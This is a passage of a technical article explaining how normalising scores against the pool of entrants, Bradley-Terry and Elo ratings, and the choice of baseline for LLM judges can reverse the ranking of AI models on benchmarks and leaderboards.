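With only A and B in the pool, the lowest costs are 10 on task 1 and 25 on task 2. A scores 1 on task 1 and 1.6 on task 2, for an average of 1.3, and leads B. Adding C lowers the best cost on task 2 from 25 to 5. A's cost of 40 on that task is now eight times the best and B's is five times, so B takes the lead, with C in last place.

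### The newcomer changes the weights

Dividing the times on a task by the lowest time is the same as weighting the task by one over that lowest time. Before C joins, the weights are 1/10 for task 1 and 1/25 for task 2, so a second saved on task 1 counts two and a half times as much as a second saved on task 2. C lowers the best time on task 2 to 5 seconds, which raises that task's weight to 1/5, so a second saved on task 2 then counts twice as much as a second saved on task 1.

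A is 10 seconds faster than B on task 1 and 15 seconds slower on task 2. Its advantage on task 1 is worth 10/10, or 1 point before averaging. Its disadvantage on task 2 is worth 15 divided by the fastest time there, or 0.6 points without C and 3 points with C. A therefore leads only while the fastest time on task 2 is above 15 seconds. If an entrant that took 16 seconds on task 2 replaced C, A would still lead, but B would lead if that entrant took 14 seconds.

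This mechanism differs from the one that causes reversals in mean rank. A newcomer changes the gap between two systems' mean ranks only through tasks where it finishes between them. C beats both systems on task 2 and loses to both on task 1, so it doesn't change the gap.

Other common scales work in much the same way. Most of them subtract something from each result and divide by something else. If $x_t(i)$ is system *i*'s result on task *t*, $b_t$ is the amount subtracted, $s_t$ is the divisor and there are *m* tasks, then

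$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\frac{x_t(i)-b_t}{s_t}$$

and the gap between A and B is

$$\text{score}(A)-\text{score}(B) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\frac{x_t(A)-x_t(B)}{s_t}$$

An evaluator can subtract the pool's best, worst or average result from every score on a task without changing the ranking, because every entrant loses the same amount. Only the divisor can affect the ranking. Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest result and divides by the range, so the results run from 0 to 1. A z-score subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the results are.

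With only two systems, both of these methods reduce each task to a win or a loss, so A and B would tie. If the original pool also includes a system D, with costs of 15 and 100, the ranking of A and B reverses when C joins. The table shows their average scores before and after C joins, where lower is still better.

| Method | Divisor | With D | With D and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by lowest | Lowest result | A 1.30, B 1.50 | A 4.50, B 3.50 |
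| Divide by highest | Highest result | A 0.45, B 0.63 | A 0.25, B 0.23 |
| Min-max | Range | A 0.10, B 0.50 | A 0.18, B 0.16 |
| Z-score | Standard deviation | A −0.84, B 0.15 | A −0.39, B −0.47 |

A leads under every method before C arrives, and B leads under every method afterwards.

The methods differ in which new entrants can change a task's weight. Dividing by the lowest score, the highest score or the range leaves the weight unchanged unless an entrant sets a new extreme, but a single entrant that does so can change it a great deal, however large the pool. Suppose 100 systems have scores spread evenly between 60 and 90 on a task, and someone enters a broken system that scores 0. The range triples from 30 to 90, so min-max scaling cuts the task's weight to a third. The standard deviation rises from about 8.7 to 11.4, which cuts the weight under z-scores by about a quarter. However, almost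 any new entrant changes the standard deviation a little, even one with a middling score.

Reweighting the tasks can reverse the order of two systems only if each does better than the other on some tasks. If one system does better on every task, it stays ahead because the weights are always positive.

The newcomer doesn't have to be strange to change the ranking, either. Suppose higher scores are better, and an evaluator divides each score by the best in the pool for that test. Model P scores 8 per cent on a very hard test and 70 per cent on an easier one, while Q scores 4 and 80. P leads with an average of 0.94 against 0.75. Then a much stronger model scores 40 on the hard test and 80 on the easier one. P's average drops to 0.54 and Q's to 0.55, which puts Q ahead of P. The new best score made the hard test count for only a fifth as much as before, and P's advantage over Q was on that test.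 When lower scores are better, a new best score makes its task count for more, as C's did.

### Geometric means cancel the divisor

An evaluator who wants to keep the ratios can avoid the problem by multiplying them instead of adding them. The geometric mean of *m* numbers is the *m*th root of their product. For costs divided by the pool's lowest cost on each task, it is

$$\left(\prod_{t=1}^{m}\frac{x_t(i)}{\min_t}\right)^{1/m} = \frac{\left(\prod_{t} x_t(i)\right)^{1/m}}{\left(\prod_{t} \min_t\right)^{1/m}}$$

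The denominator on the right is the same for every system, so a newcomer that changes it raises or lowers everyone's score by the same factor. In the first example, A scores 1.26 and B 1.41 without C, and 2.83 and 3.16 with it. A is ahead by the same ratio both times. Taking logarithms also shows this, because division becomes subtraction, and subtracting a constant from each task doesn't change the ranking.

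In *How Not to Lie with Statistics* (1986), Philip Fleming and John Wallace recommended using the geometric mean to compare computers, because the choice of reference machine then cannot affect their ranking.

A geometric mean treats halving the time any task takes as equally valuable, whether that saves one second or an hour. It ties B and C because 20 × 25 and 100 × 5 are both 500, even though running both tasks would take 45 seconds with B and 105 with C. It also ranks A first, although B has the lowest total. A single zero makes the whole score zero, which is a problem for hard tests that many models fail completely. Min-max scores always contain zeros, so taking their geometric mean doesn't help.

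### Rank reversal in the Analytic Hierarchy Process

Decision researchers argued about the same arithmetic in the 1980s. The Analytic Hierarchy Process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, helps people choose between options such as suppliers or building sites. The user judges how many times better one option is than another on each criterion. The method turns these judgments into scores, divides them by the pool's total so that they add up to 1 on each criterion, and then averages them across criteria, weighted by each criterion's importance.

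In 1983 Valerie Belton and Tony Gear published a counterexample in *On a Short-coming of Saaty's Method of Analytic Hierarchies*. It has three equally important criteria, and higher numbers are better. The options are renamed here to avoid confusion with the systems above.

| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Score, three options | Score, with the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
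| X | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Y | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Z | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Copy of Y | 9 | 1 | 9 | – | 0.29 |

Y leads X, but adding an exact copy of Y puts X ahead. The copy raises the total on criterion 1, where Y has its big advantage, from 11 to 20, which nearly halves that criterion's weight. The total on criterion 2, where X is strong, only rises from 11 to 12.

Belton and Gear proposed dividing by the highest result instead of the total. Adding a copy, or any other option that doesn't exceed the highest result on any criterion, then leaves the existing scores unchanged, and Y stays ahead of X by 0.70 to 0.67. But an option that does exceed one can still reverse the ranking. If a new option scored 18 on criterion 1 and 1 on the others, Y would fall to 0.54 and X only to 0.65. Saaty and Luis Vargas made this objection in their 1984 reply, *The Legitimacy of Rank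 Reversal*.

They also defended reversals as sometimes correct, because copies can make an option less valuable if part of its value came from being rare. Saaty later offered both versions, dividing by the total for choices where scarcity matters and by the best for choices where it doesn't. His third method rates options against fixed standards, so a new option cannot affect the others. Critics were not satisfied, and James Dyer argued in *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (1990) that the rankings were arbitrary.

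The scarcity defence is reasonable for some questions about AI. An investor may care whether a model can do something its competitors can't. But a company choosing a model to write its software needs working code, and that code is just as useful if ten other models could have written it. Benchmarks are usually presented as answering the company's kind of question.

### Performance profiles

Researchers who test optimisation software found a related problem in performance profiles, a type of chart. Elizabeth Dolan and Jorge Moré introduced these charts in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles* (2002) as an alternative to total running times and ranks.

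A performance profile divides each program's time on a problem by the fastest time any program achieved on it. For every factor τ, the profile then shows the share of problems on which a program was within τ times the fastest. At τ = 1 this is the share on which it was fastest, and at τ = 2 the share on which it took at most twice as long as the fastest. One bad result can make an average of ratios huge, but in a profile it counts only as one problem outside the limit.

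The fastest time still comes from the pool. Suppose three programs take these times on three problems:

| Program | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Within twice the fastest, first two programs only | Within twice the fastest, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 | 30 | 67% | 0% |
| Second | 30 | 30 | 10 | 33% | 33% |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 100 | – | 67% |

The third program is so fast on problems 1 and 2 that the first program's lead over the second there no longer shows. Nicholas Gould and Jennifer Scott described this effect in *A Note on Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software* (2016), using real data and an artificial example. They concluded that a profile shows which program is most often within a given factor of the best, but that readers cannot safely use it to rank the others. To compare the runners-up, one has to remove the winner and redraw the chart.

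The warning applies to MLGym, a 2025 benchmark for agents that do machine-learning research, because it uses performance profiles to combine its tasks. Someone who uses its chart to choose between the second- and third-ranked agents could be misled by how well the top agent performs.

### Does it depend on how varied the tasks are?

Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, connects rank reversal to the number of independent things a benchmark measures. The paper calls this the effective dimension and calculates it from the correlations between tasks:

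$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i^2}$$

Here *k* is the number of tasks and the λs are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which measure how much of the variation lies in each independent direction. The effective dimension is *k* if the tasks are uncorrelated and 1 if they are perfectly correlated. Wang found values between 2.86 and 4.80 among the better half of the models on three public leaderboards, which had between 6 and 12 tasks each.

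According to the claim about reversals, if the effective dimension is below *n* − 1, where *n* is the number of models, adding one model can reverse the order of two others under any method that rescales by the pool; if the dimension is at least *n* − 1, no reversal is possible under any method that is unaffected by adding a constant to a task's scores.

The second half is of little practical use, because the condition is almost impossible to meet. The scores of *n* models can vary in at most *n* − 1 directions, so the effective dimension cannot exceed *n* − 1, and reaches it only in perfectly balanced cases. Wang's three leaderboards had 229, 148 and 19 models in their top halves, so none was close to that value.

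The claim also appears to be false. Higher scores are better in the next table. The first three models' scores on the two tasks have a correlation of exactly zero, so the effective dimension is 2, which equals *n* − 1. The average scores use min-max scaling, which does remove any constant added to every score on a task.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Score, first three models | Score, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
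| First | 0 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Second | 2 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Third | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fourth | 1 | 30 | – | 0.75 |

Adding the fourth model puts the third ahead of the first, even though the pool met the condition for immunity. As usual, the reversal happened because a record on task 2 reduced that task's weight.

A low effective dimension doesn't show whether a newcomer can reverse the ranking of two models. If all the tasks are perfectly and positively correlated, the effective dimension is 1, its minimum, and no newcomer can reverse a ranking because the tasks all agree. Two tasks with perfectly opposite results also have an effective dimension of 1, but reversals are easy there. Reversals depend on whether the tasks disagree about the two models being compared, which fits Zhang and Hardt's finding that more diverse benchmarks had less stable rankings.

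Wang's experiments are more useful than the theorem. In 98 per cent of random draws of 12 models, at least one pair changed order, though a single reversal is easy to get when each draw contains 66 pairs. The reversals occurred only with scoring methods that depend on the population of models, as the formula for the gap predicts. The paper's most striking figure is that the top model changed in 92 per cent of trials, but those trials split the benchmarks at random, so the figure reflects the choice of tasks rather than the pool.

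### Where recent agent benchmarks get their scales

Designers of agent benchmarks have to combine results as different as investment returns and the error of a trained model, and some scale each result against the others in the pool. *Herculean* (Peng, Xie et al., 2026) tested 30 combinations of a language model and an agent program on four kinds of financial work. It converts each result into a percentile rank, 100 × (*n* − *r*)/(*n* − 1), where *r* is the rank among *n* combinations. Without ties, this is the percentage of the other combinations beaten, so it behaves like a win rate.

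The auditing score uses only accuracy, so a new entrant can change the scores but not their order. The trading score averages percentile ranks for three measures on each of four shares, so two combinations can swap places when a third joins. They can also swap places overall, because the overall score averages the scores for the four kinds of work.

The percentiles are also easy to misread. The best combination overall scores 53.5 on trading, its weakest area, which means only that it beat roughly half of its rivals, averaged over the measures. Adding a dozen very weak agents would raise that score, yet Peng and colleagues cite it as a sign that even the strongest system is unreliable. A high percentile doesn't necessarily mean good performance either. The most accurate auditor gets 100 while answering only 54.73 per cent of cases correctly. Only seven of the 30 combinations made money on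 hedging, so the one ranked eighth by return gets 76 for that measure without having made a profit. The raw results, which the paper also publishes, are stronger evidence of unreliability. For example, no combination had positive returns on all four shares.

Other designers take the scale from outside the current pool, and these scales can differ in how fixed they are. *InnoGym* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) builds a benchmark from past competitions and open research problems. The researchers replaced scores that depended on the other participants, which some of the original contests used, with absolute scores. To check that the new scores largely preserved the original rankings, they required a correlation of at least 0.9 between the old and new scores and at least 0.8 between the old and new rankings.

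Zhang and colleagues measure an agent's gain, which is its score minus the best known score (the record), and a ratio, which is the gain divided by the record. Subtracting the record can't reorder agents that have completed the same tasks. Dividing by it weights each task by one over the record, just as dividing by the pool's best score weights each task by one over that score, so the ratio is an anchored score only while the record stays fixed. They describe the set of known solutions as dynamic, so a new record could change the weights.

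The size of this effect depends on how far the record can move. In a circle-packing task, the best leaderboard score was 2.635, and the paper mentions another system that reached 2.65. Using 2.65 as the record would reduce the task's weight by about half of one per cent. In a task about detecting hidden flaws in models, the record was 57.7. Raising it to 100 would reduce the task's weight by 42 per cent.

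Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MLS-Bench*, anchor their scores to methods that people designed. The benchmark asks agents to invent better machine-learning methods, and on each measure the worst human baseline scores 0 and the best scores 0.5. For a measure with a known limit, the formula is

$$\left(\frac{x - x_{\text{floor}}}{x_{\text{bound}} - x_{\text{floor}}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

where the floor is the worst baseline, the bound is the best possible result, and γ is whatever exponent gives the best baseline 0.5. If the baselines reach 60 and 80 per cent accuracy and the limit is 100, γ is 1 and an agent at 90 per cent scores 0.75. Another agent's results cannot change this.

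A new human method could change existing scores. If the researchers added a baseline with 90 per cent accuracy, γ would rise to about 2.4, and the score for an unchanged result of 80 per cent would drop from 0.5 to 0.19. Lyu and colleagues want every task to include the strongest established method they can reproduce, so they will eventually have to choose between keeping the baselines up to date and keeping old scores comparable, unless they publish numbered versions.

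They also combine the scores from a task's different settings with a geometric mean, to stop a method from making up for failure in one setting with success in another. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43. The geometric mean isn't needed to cancel a divisor here, because the anchors are already fixed.

A calibration set can also anchor the scale. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models and 50 people on games that mix cooperation and competition. Most of its behavioural measures, such as the rate of cooperation, run from 0 to 1. It also checks whether a model's actions, stated reasoning and messages agree. To put these on a common scale, one of its recommended methods uses the 5th and 95th percentiles of a separate calibration set. If that set stays the same, new models don't affect the scale. Even if someone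 recalculated the percentiles, one extreme model would shift them less than it would shift a minimum or maximum.

Fixing the scale doesn't remove all of the pool's influence here, because the models play against each other. Xie and colleagues pair each model with every type of opponent in their evaluation pool, and a model may well cooperate more with some opponents than with others. Changing the opponents could therefore change its raw results before any scaling.

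The most stable anchors are the theoretical limits of a measure. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares programs that carry out machine-learning research on 18 tasks. It divides a program's improvement over the starting code by the distance between the best and worst possible results. For accuracy, that distance is always 1, so no entrant can change it. But as with a plain average, a task on which accuracy can realistically rise only from 0.90 to 0.92 hardly counts. Measures with no worst possible value also need a special rule.

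Zou and colleagues also report a win rate, which doesn't change if someone replaces a measure with its logarithm or square. The top two of their six agents had average improvements of 0.193 and 0.192 and win rates of 58.5 and 57.4 per cent. They later built a seventh agent that beat both. Including it in the comparison could change the first six agents' win rates, but not their average improvements.

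### Two indices that combine many benchmarks

Readers are more likely to meet an overall index than any of these benchmarks. Two of the best known handle the pool differently.

The Epoch Capabilities Index comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Its method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), extends the Rasch model that Stanford's researchers used for individual questions. It gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope α. The predicted score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

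$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A computer finds the values that best fit all the available results, so models don't need to have taken the same tests. This is very useful when companies publish results on different tests and old benchmarks saturate.

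A new model can also change the scores of existing ones. Its results help determine each benchmark's estimated difficulty and slope, which affect the score of every model that took that benchmark. Suppose model A took only the first of two benchmarks, model B took only the second, and each scored 60 per cent. If the models that took both did equally well on the two, A and B look equally capable. If a new model then scores 70 per cent on the first benchmark and 50 per cent on the second, the second looks harder, and B moves ahead of A. The real index uses more results for each model, which makes such changes smaller. Even when two models have taken the same benchmarks, new slope estimates can change how much each benchmark counts.

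When Epoch AI launched the index in 2025, it set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Fixing two models' scores sets where the scale starts and how large a point is, but other models can still move relative to them, so the index isn't an anchored score in the sense used here. To stop a new model from changing older models' scores, Epoch AI would have to hold the difficulties and slopes fixed when adding it. It couldn't then correct estimates based on few results, so some movement may be worth accepting.

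Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, publishes an Intelligence Index that is mostly a weighted average of absolute scores. Version 4, introduced in January 2026 and since replaced, combined ten tests in four equally weighted groups: agents, coding, general abilities and scientific reasoning. When the tests and weights are fixed, adding a new model cannot change an older model's average unless a test is scored by comparing models' answers with each other. One of the ten tests, GDPval-AA, produced a rating from such comparisons, and that kind of rating can change when models are added unless the company freezes it.

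When Artificial Analysis changes the tests or their weights, it issues a new version and recalculates the scores, so two models can change places even if no model has joined or left. Readers can at least see from the version number that the scores before and after are not comparable. A joint fit like Epoch AI's can include a new benchmark without a break in the series, but when an old model's score moves by a point, readers have to find out whether a new benchmark, a new model or a corrected result caused the change.

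## Why an Elo-style rating depends on who else is rated

If the statistical model behind an Elo-style rating describes the pairwise votes correctly, each system has a strength that doesn't depend on the comparison pool, and more votes bring its rating closer to that strength. If the model is wrong, the rating also depends on which opponents the system met and how often. Chess players talk about "a 2,000 player" without naming the opponents, and readers of AI leaderboards treat systems the same way, but this is justified only if the statistical model is correct.

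### From votes to ratings

Most of these leaderboards use the Bradley-Terry model. Ernst Zermelo published it in 1928 as a way to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023). It gives each system *i* a positive strength $\pi_i$. The chance that *i* beats *j* is

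$$p_{ij} = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j} = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}$$

where $R_i = 400\log_{10}\pi_i$ is the same strength on the Elo scale. A system with twice another's strength wins two matches out of three and has a rating about 120 points higher. A gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1.

The fit looks for the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. If *i* beat *j* on $w_{ij}$ occasions, the probability of all the votes together, called the likelihood, is

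$$L = \prod_{i \neq j}\left(\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}\right)^{w_{ij}}$$

Taking the logarithm and setting its slope to zero for each system's strength gives one equation per system:

$$w_i = \sum_{j\neq i} n_{ij}\,\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}$$

Here $w_i$ is the system's total number of wins and $n_{ij}$ is the number of times it met *j*. The right-hand side is the number of wins the model expects, so in the solution each system's expected wins equal its actual wins. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, describe a simple method that starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts the strengths until the two sides agree. They also explain when no finite solution exists. A system that has won every match has no finite rating that fits best, because raising its rating always makes the votes more probable. The same problem arises if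 the pool splits into two groups and one group has won every match between them.

The only match results in the equations are each system's total wins, so once the schedule of matches is fixed, the ratings don't depend on which opponents a system beat.

### If the model is true

If votes follow the formula and there are unlimited votes, each system wins exactly the share of matches that the true strengths imply, so the true strengths solve the equations. This holds for any pool and any schedule that connects the systems, and the solution is unique except that all the strengths can be multiplied by the same positive number. Adding system C therefore doesn't change the ratio of A's strength to B's, or their order.

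*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the ideal case in which unlimited votes would produce one correct ranking. With limited votes, luck affects the order, and the paper shows that a developer can benefit from entering copies of a model because of this luck alone.

The ideal case also gives the best reason to let other systems influence a comparison between two. If A and B have been compared only ten times but each has been compared with C a thousand times, their records against C are much better evidence of their relative strength than the ten direct votes.

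An Elo-style model can use indirect evidence because it assumes that odds multiply. If A beats B 55 per cent of the time, the odds are 1.22 to 1. If B beats C 65 per cent of the time, the odds are 1.86 to 1. Multiplying these gives A odds of 2.27 to 1 against C, or a 69 per cent chance of winning.

The psychologist Duncan Luce stated a more general version of this assumption in 1959. Luce's choice axiom concerns choices from sets of any size. Let $P_T(i)$ be the chance that someone picks *i* from the full set *T*. For any smaller set *S* that contains *i*, the axiom requires

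$$P_S(i) = \frac{P_T(i)}{\sum_{k\in S}P_T(k)}$$

Luce's choice axiom says that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing A and B stays the same whatever other options are offered. If people offered three answers choose A 40 per cent of the time, B 20 per cent and C 40 per cent, then people offered only A and B must choose A two times out of three. Applied to pairs, the axiom gives the Bradley-Terry formula. Economists often call this property "independence of irrelevant alternatives", but it concerns choice probabilities and differs from Arrow's condition of the same name.

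According to Hamilton and colleagues, Luce defended the axiom for simple decisions but expected complex choices to depend on how people grouped the options while deciding. Choosing between two long chatbot answers is arguably a complex choice.

### How a third system reverses the order

Now suppose that A and C split their matches evenly, instead of A winning 69 per cent. The table shows each system's share of matches won when every pair meets equally often. The fitted ratings average zero.

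| System | Against A | Against B | Against C | Expected wins per round | Fitted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.05 | +12 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 0.65 | 1.10 | +23 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.35 | – | 0.85 | −35 |

A beats B 55 per cent of the time, so A leads by 35 points when only the two are rated. If C joins the pool, B leads by 12 points, even though A's win rate against B is unchanged.

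When every pair of systems plays the same number of matches, the fitted ratings always rank systems by total wins. Of any two systems, the one with the higher rating has a better expected result against every other opponent and is expected to win more than half of the matches between the two. It therefore has more expected wins in total, and the fit makes expected wins equal actual wins. B has 1.10 wins per round and A has 1.05, so B must rank above A.

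Matching the totals makes the fit wrong for every pair. It implies that A beats B 48 per cent of the time instead of 55, A beats C 57 per cent instead of 50, and B beats C 58 per cent instead of 65. More votes would not help, because the example already uses exact percentages, but comparing the fitted and actual results for each pair would reveal the problem.

The reversal can happen without a Condorcet cycle or even a tie. If A beat C 51 per cent of the time, it would beat both B and C more often than not, but its total of 1.06 would still be lower than B's.

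Changing how often the pairs meet can also reverse the order. If the three systems and all the percentages stay the same, but A and B meet 200 times while each meets C 100 times, A wins 160 of its 300 matches and B wins 155 of its 300, so A leads by about 7 points. The order changes when A and B meet one and a half times as often as each of them meets C. Whoever writes the pairing rule can therefore decide whether A or B comes first without changing any preferences.

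*Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (Spearing, Tawn and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme case. Of three rock-paper-scissors players, one always plays rock, one paper and one scissors. If every pair meets equally often, a fitted Elo-style model rates the players equally and gives each a 50 per cent chance of winning any match, although every result is certain. If rock and scissors meet more often than the other pairs, rock is rated highest. If they meet twice as often, rock's rating is about 73 points above paper's, even though paper always beats rock.

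### Why real votes depart from the model

The percentages in the example could come from users who never contradict themselves. Suppose that 100 users each have a fixed ranking of the three systems:

| Number of users | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | A | B | C |
| 30 | C | B | A |
| 15 | B | C | A |
| 5 | C | A | B |

A beats B for 55 users, A and C split the users evenly, and B beats C for 65. The Borda counts are 105 for A, 110 for B and 85 for C, which are the totals from the previous table multiplied by 100. B therefore scores higher than A, although more users prefer A to B. This reversal has the same cause as reversals in mean rank. Fifteen users rank C between B and A, which puts B two places ahead of A instead of one, and no user who prefers A to B ranks C between them.

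Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by their Borda count, given unlimited votes and pairs drawn uniformly at random. They define an option's Borda count as its average chance of being preferred to another option. They were studying how developers train chatbots on human preferences, which often involves fitting the same model to people's choices between answers. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, apply the result to AI leaderboards, where it means that a new opponent can change the order by changing the averages.

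Differences between prompts have the same effect as differences between users. Suppose that half the prompts are about coding and half about writing. On coding, A beats both B and C 90 per cent of the time, and B and C are equal. On writing, A and B are equal, and each beats C 90 per cent of the time. The Bradley-Terry model fits each kind of prompt exactly. In the combined votes, A beats B 70 per cent of the time and B beats C 70 per cent of the time, so the model predicts that A beats C 84 per cent of the time, but A actually does so 90 per cent of the time. Fleisig and colleagues report that win rates in Arena's data vary widely between languages and between skills.

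The order of the ratings can stay the same across pools even when the formula doesn't hold exactly. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that if judges' opinions of each option vary randomly around its average value, and do so in the same way for every option, the fit generally ranks the options by average value, which doesn't depend on the pool. The condition fails when users disagree much more about some models than about others, as they might about one that writes very long answers.

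When the condition fails, a rating may not reflect how much people value a system. In an example from the same paper, a chatbot advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, while a minority would benefit greatly from hearing about it. The fitted ratings favour answers that leave the grant out, because a vote doesn't record how much the choice matters to the voter.

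The link to the Borda count weakens when some pairs meet more often than others. In experiments on language models that predict outcomes, *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) drew most of the options from a model's own predictions instead of sampling pairs uniformly. The fitted order then differed from the Borda count in 107 of 153 conditions. On Arena, a pair of models typically has tens to hundreds of votes, according to Hays and colleagues, so Arena's ranking is only approximately a Borda ranking.

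The systems' strengths can themselves be non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors. One model might beat a second by being more accurate but lose to a friendlier third, even though the second beats the third. A single number per system cannot represent this. According to *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026), the fit gives the closest transitive approximation, which distorts the ranking. Such patterns also occur in real competitions. When Spearing and colleagues added terms for particular match-ups to the model, it predicted American League baseball results better in each of the nine seasons they studied.

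### AI judges and the choice of baseline

Evaluators often replace human voters with a language model that judges pairs of answers. To save money, they may compare each system with only one baseline model, as the popular benchmarks AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard do. The win rate against a fixed baseline is an anchored score, so new entrants can't change it, but a different baseline can produce a different order. In the earlier example, B scores 65 per cent against C and A scores 50, although A beats B when they meet. If the Bradley-Terry model were true, every baseline would give the same order, given enough comparisons.

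In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) used 20 models on AlpacaEval to test whether an LLM judge's preferences are transitive. They first measured the share of instructions on which the judge's preferences among three models were non-transitive. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the share was 4.0 to 8.5 per cent, and it was highest when the three models were similar in quality. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, it was 20.9 to 22.9 per cent for every set of three.

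Position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, caused some of the non-transitive preferences. When GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge, position affected at least one of the three comparisons on more than 96 per cent of instructions, even though the researchers presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results. But GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were sometimes non-transitive even when position made no difference.

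When Xu and colleagues averaged over all the instructions, no cycles remained among the 20 models, but there were still smaller inconsistencies. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o tied, so they should have done equally well against Claude-3-Opus, but GPT-4-Turbo won 72 per cent of those comparisons and GPT-4o won 68 per cent. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, so part of this difference could be due to chance.

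The researchers then used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn. Only 20 per cent of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings, while an average of 61 per cent kept the same position between any two rankings. These figures probably overstate the effect of non-transitivity, because models of nearly equal quality can also swap places by chance when the comparisons change.

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, ran a larger test with 22 models, 750 prompts from Arena-Hard and five AI judges. They compared the ranking from each baseline with a Bradley-Terry ranking based on comparisons between all pairs of models. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-level model, whose ranking differed from the Bradley-Terry ranking on 5 of the 231 pairs. The worst was o3, whose ranking differed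 on 21 pairs.

OpenAI's o3 was also the strongest model in the pool. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts gave little information about how the others compared. A very weak baseline is also uninformative, because nearly every model beats it. The paper therefore recommends a middling baseline. It also estimates that detecting a difference between two models when one wins 55 per cent of the informative comparisons would take between 1,012 and 1,372 prompts, depending on the baseline. Arena-Hard contains fewer than that, so some of the disagreement between baselines comes from having too few prompts.

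Changing the baseline doesn't always change the ranking much. *LaoBench* (2025), a benchmark for the Lao language, repeated its comparisons with Claude Opus 4.1 as the baseline. The win rates shifted but the order stayed largely the same, though the paper doesn't quantify how stable it was.

Xu and colleagues recommend comparing every pair of models and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the results. After a correction for answer length, this ranking differed from Arena's human ranking on 13 of 190 pairs, compared with 17 for AlpacaEval's usual method. They also propose a tournament that needs fewer comparisons, which places each new model by matching it against opponents of similar strength, much like a binary search. With 20 models, a new model needs about five match-ups instead of 19.

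Both versions avoid relying on a single baseline, but they make the results depend on the pool again. Adding a model to a tournament can change the order of two others, which cannot happen when each is scored by its win rate against a fixed baseline. A large and varied pool may still be the better choice if the only available baseline is extreme.

All of these measurements come from AI judges, and human voters could be more or less consistent. Newer models might also be more consistent than the old ones Xu and colleagues used, since their stronger judge was the more consistent one. However, *Close and Sort* still found cycles in about a third of its sets of AI judgements in 2026.

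### Online Elo and match order

Arpad Elo devised his rating system for chess, and it updates the ratings after every match. The version that evaluators have used for language models has the same win-probability formula as the Bradley-Terry model. If A's rating is $R_A$ and its expected score is $E_A$, its new rating is

$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

where $S_A$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The constant *K* sets how far one result can move a rating, and chess commonly uses 16 for experienced players and 32 for novices.

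This method, known as online Elo, makes the ratings depend on the order of the matches. Suppose A and B both start at 1,000 points, *K* is 32 and each beats the other once. If A wins first, it rises to 1,016 and B falls to 984. B then wins, gains 17.5 points because it was rated lower, and finishes about three points ahead. If B wins first, A finishes about three points ahead, although their records are still identical.

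Elo gives recent matches more weight, which makes sense for chess players because their strength changes over time. A fixed version of a language model doesn't change. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) simulated 1,000 matches between two models and shuffled the order of the results. The ratings were stable when one model won at least 60 per cent of the matches but unreliable when the two were nearly equal, especially with a large *K*. In a simulation with three models, A had a 51 per cent chance of beating B. One order of the matches, with *K* at 16, left B 41 points ahead, but the average over 100 orders put A 7 points ahead.

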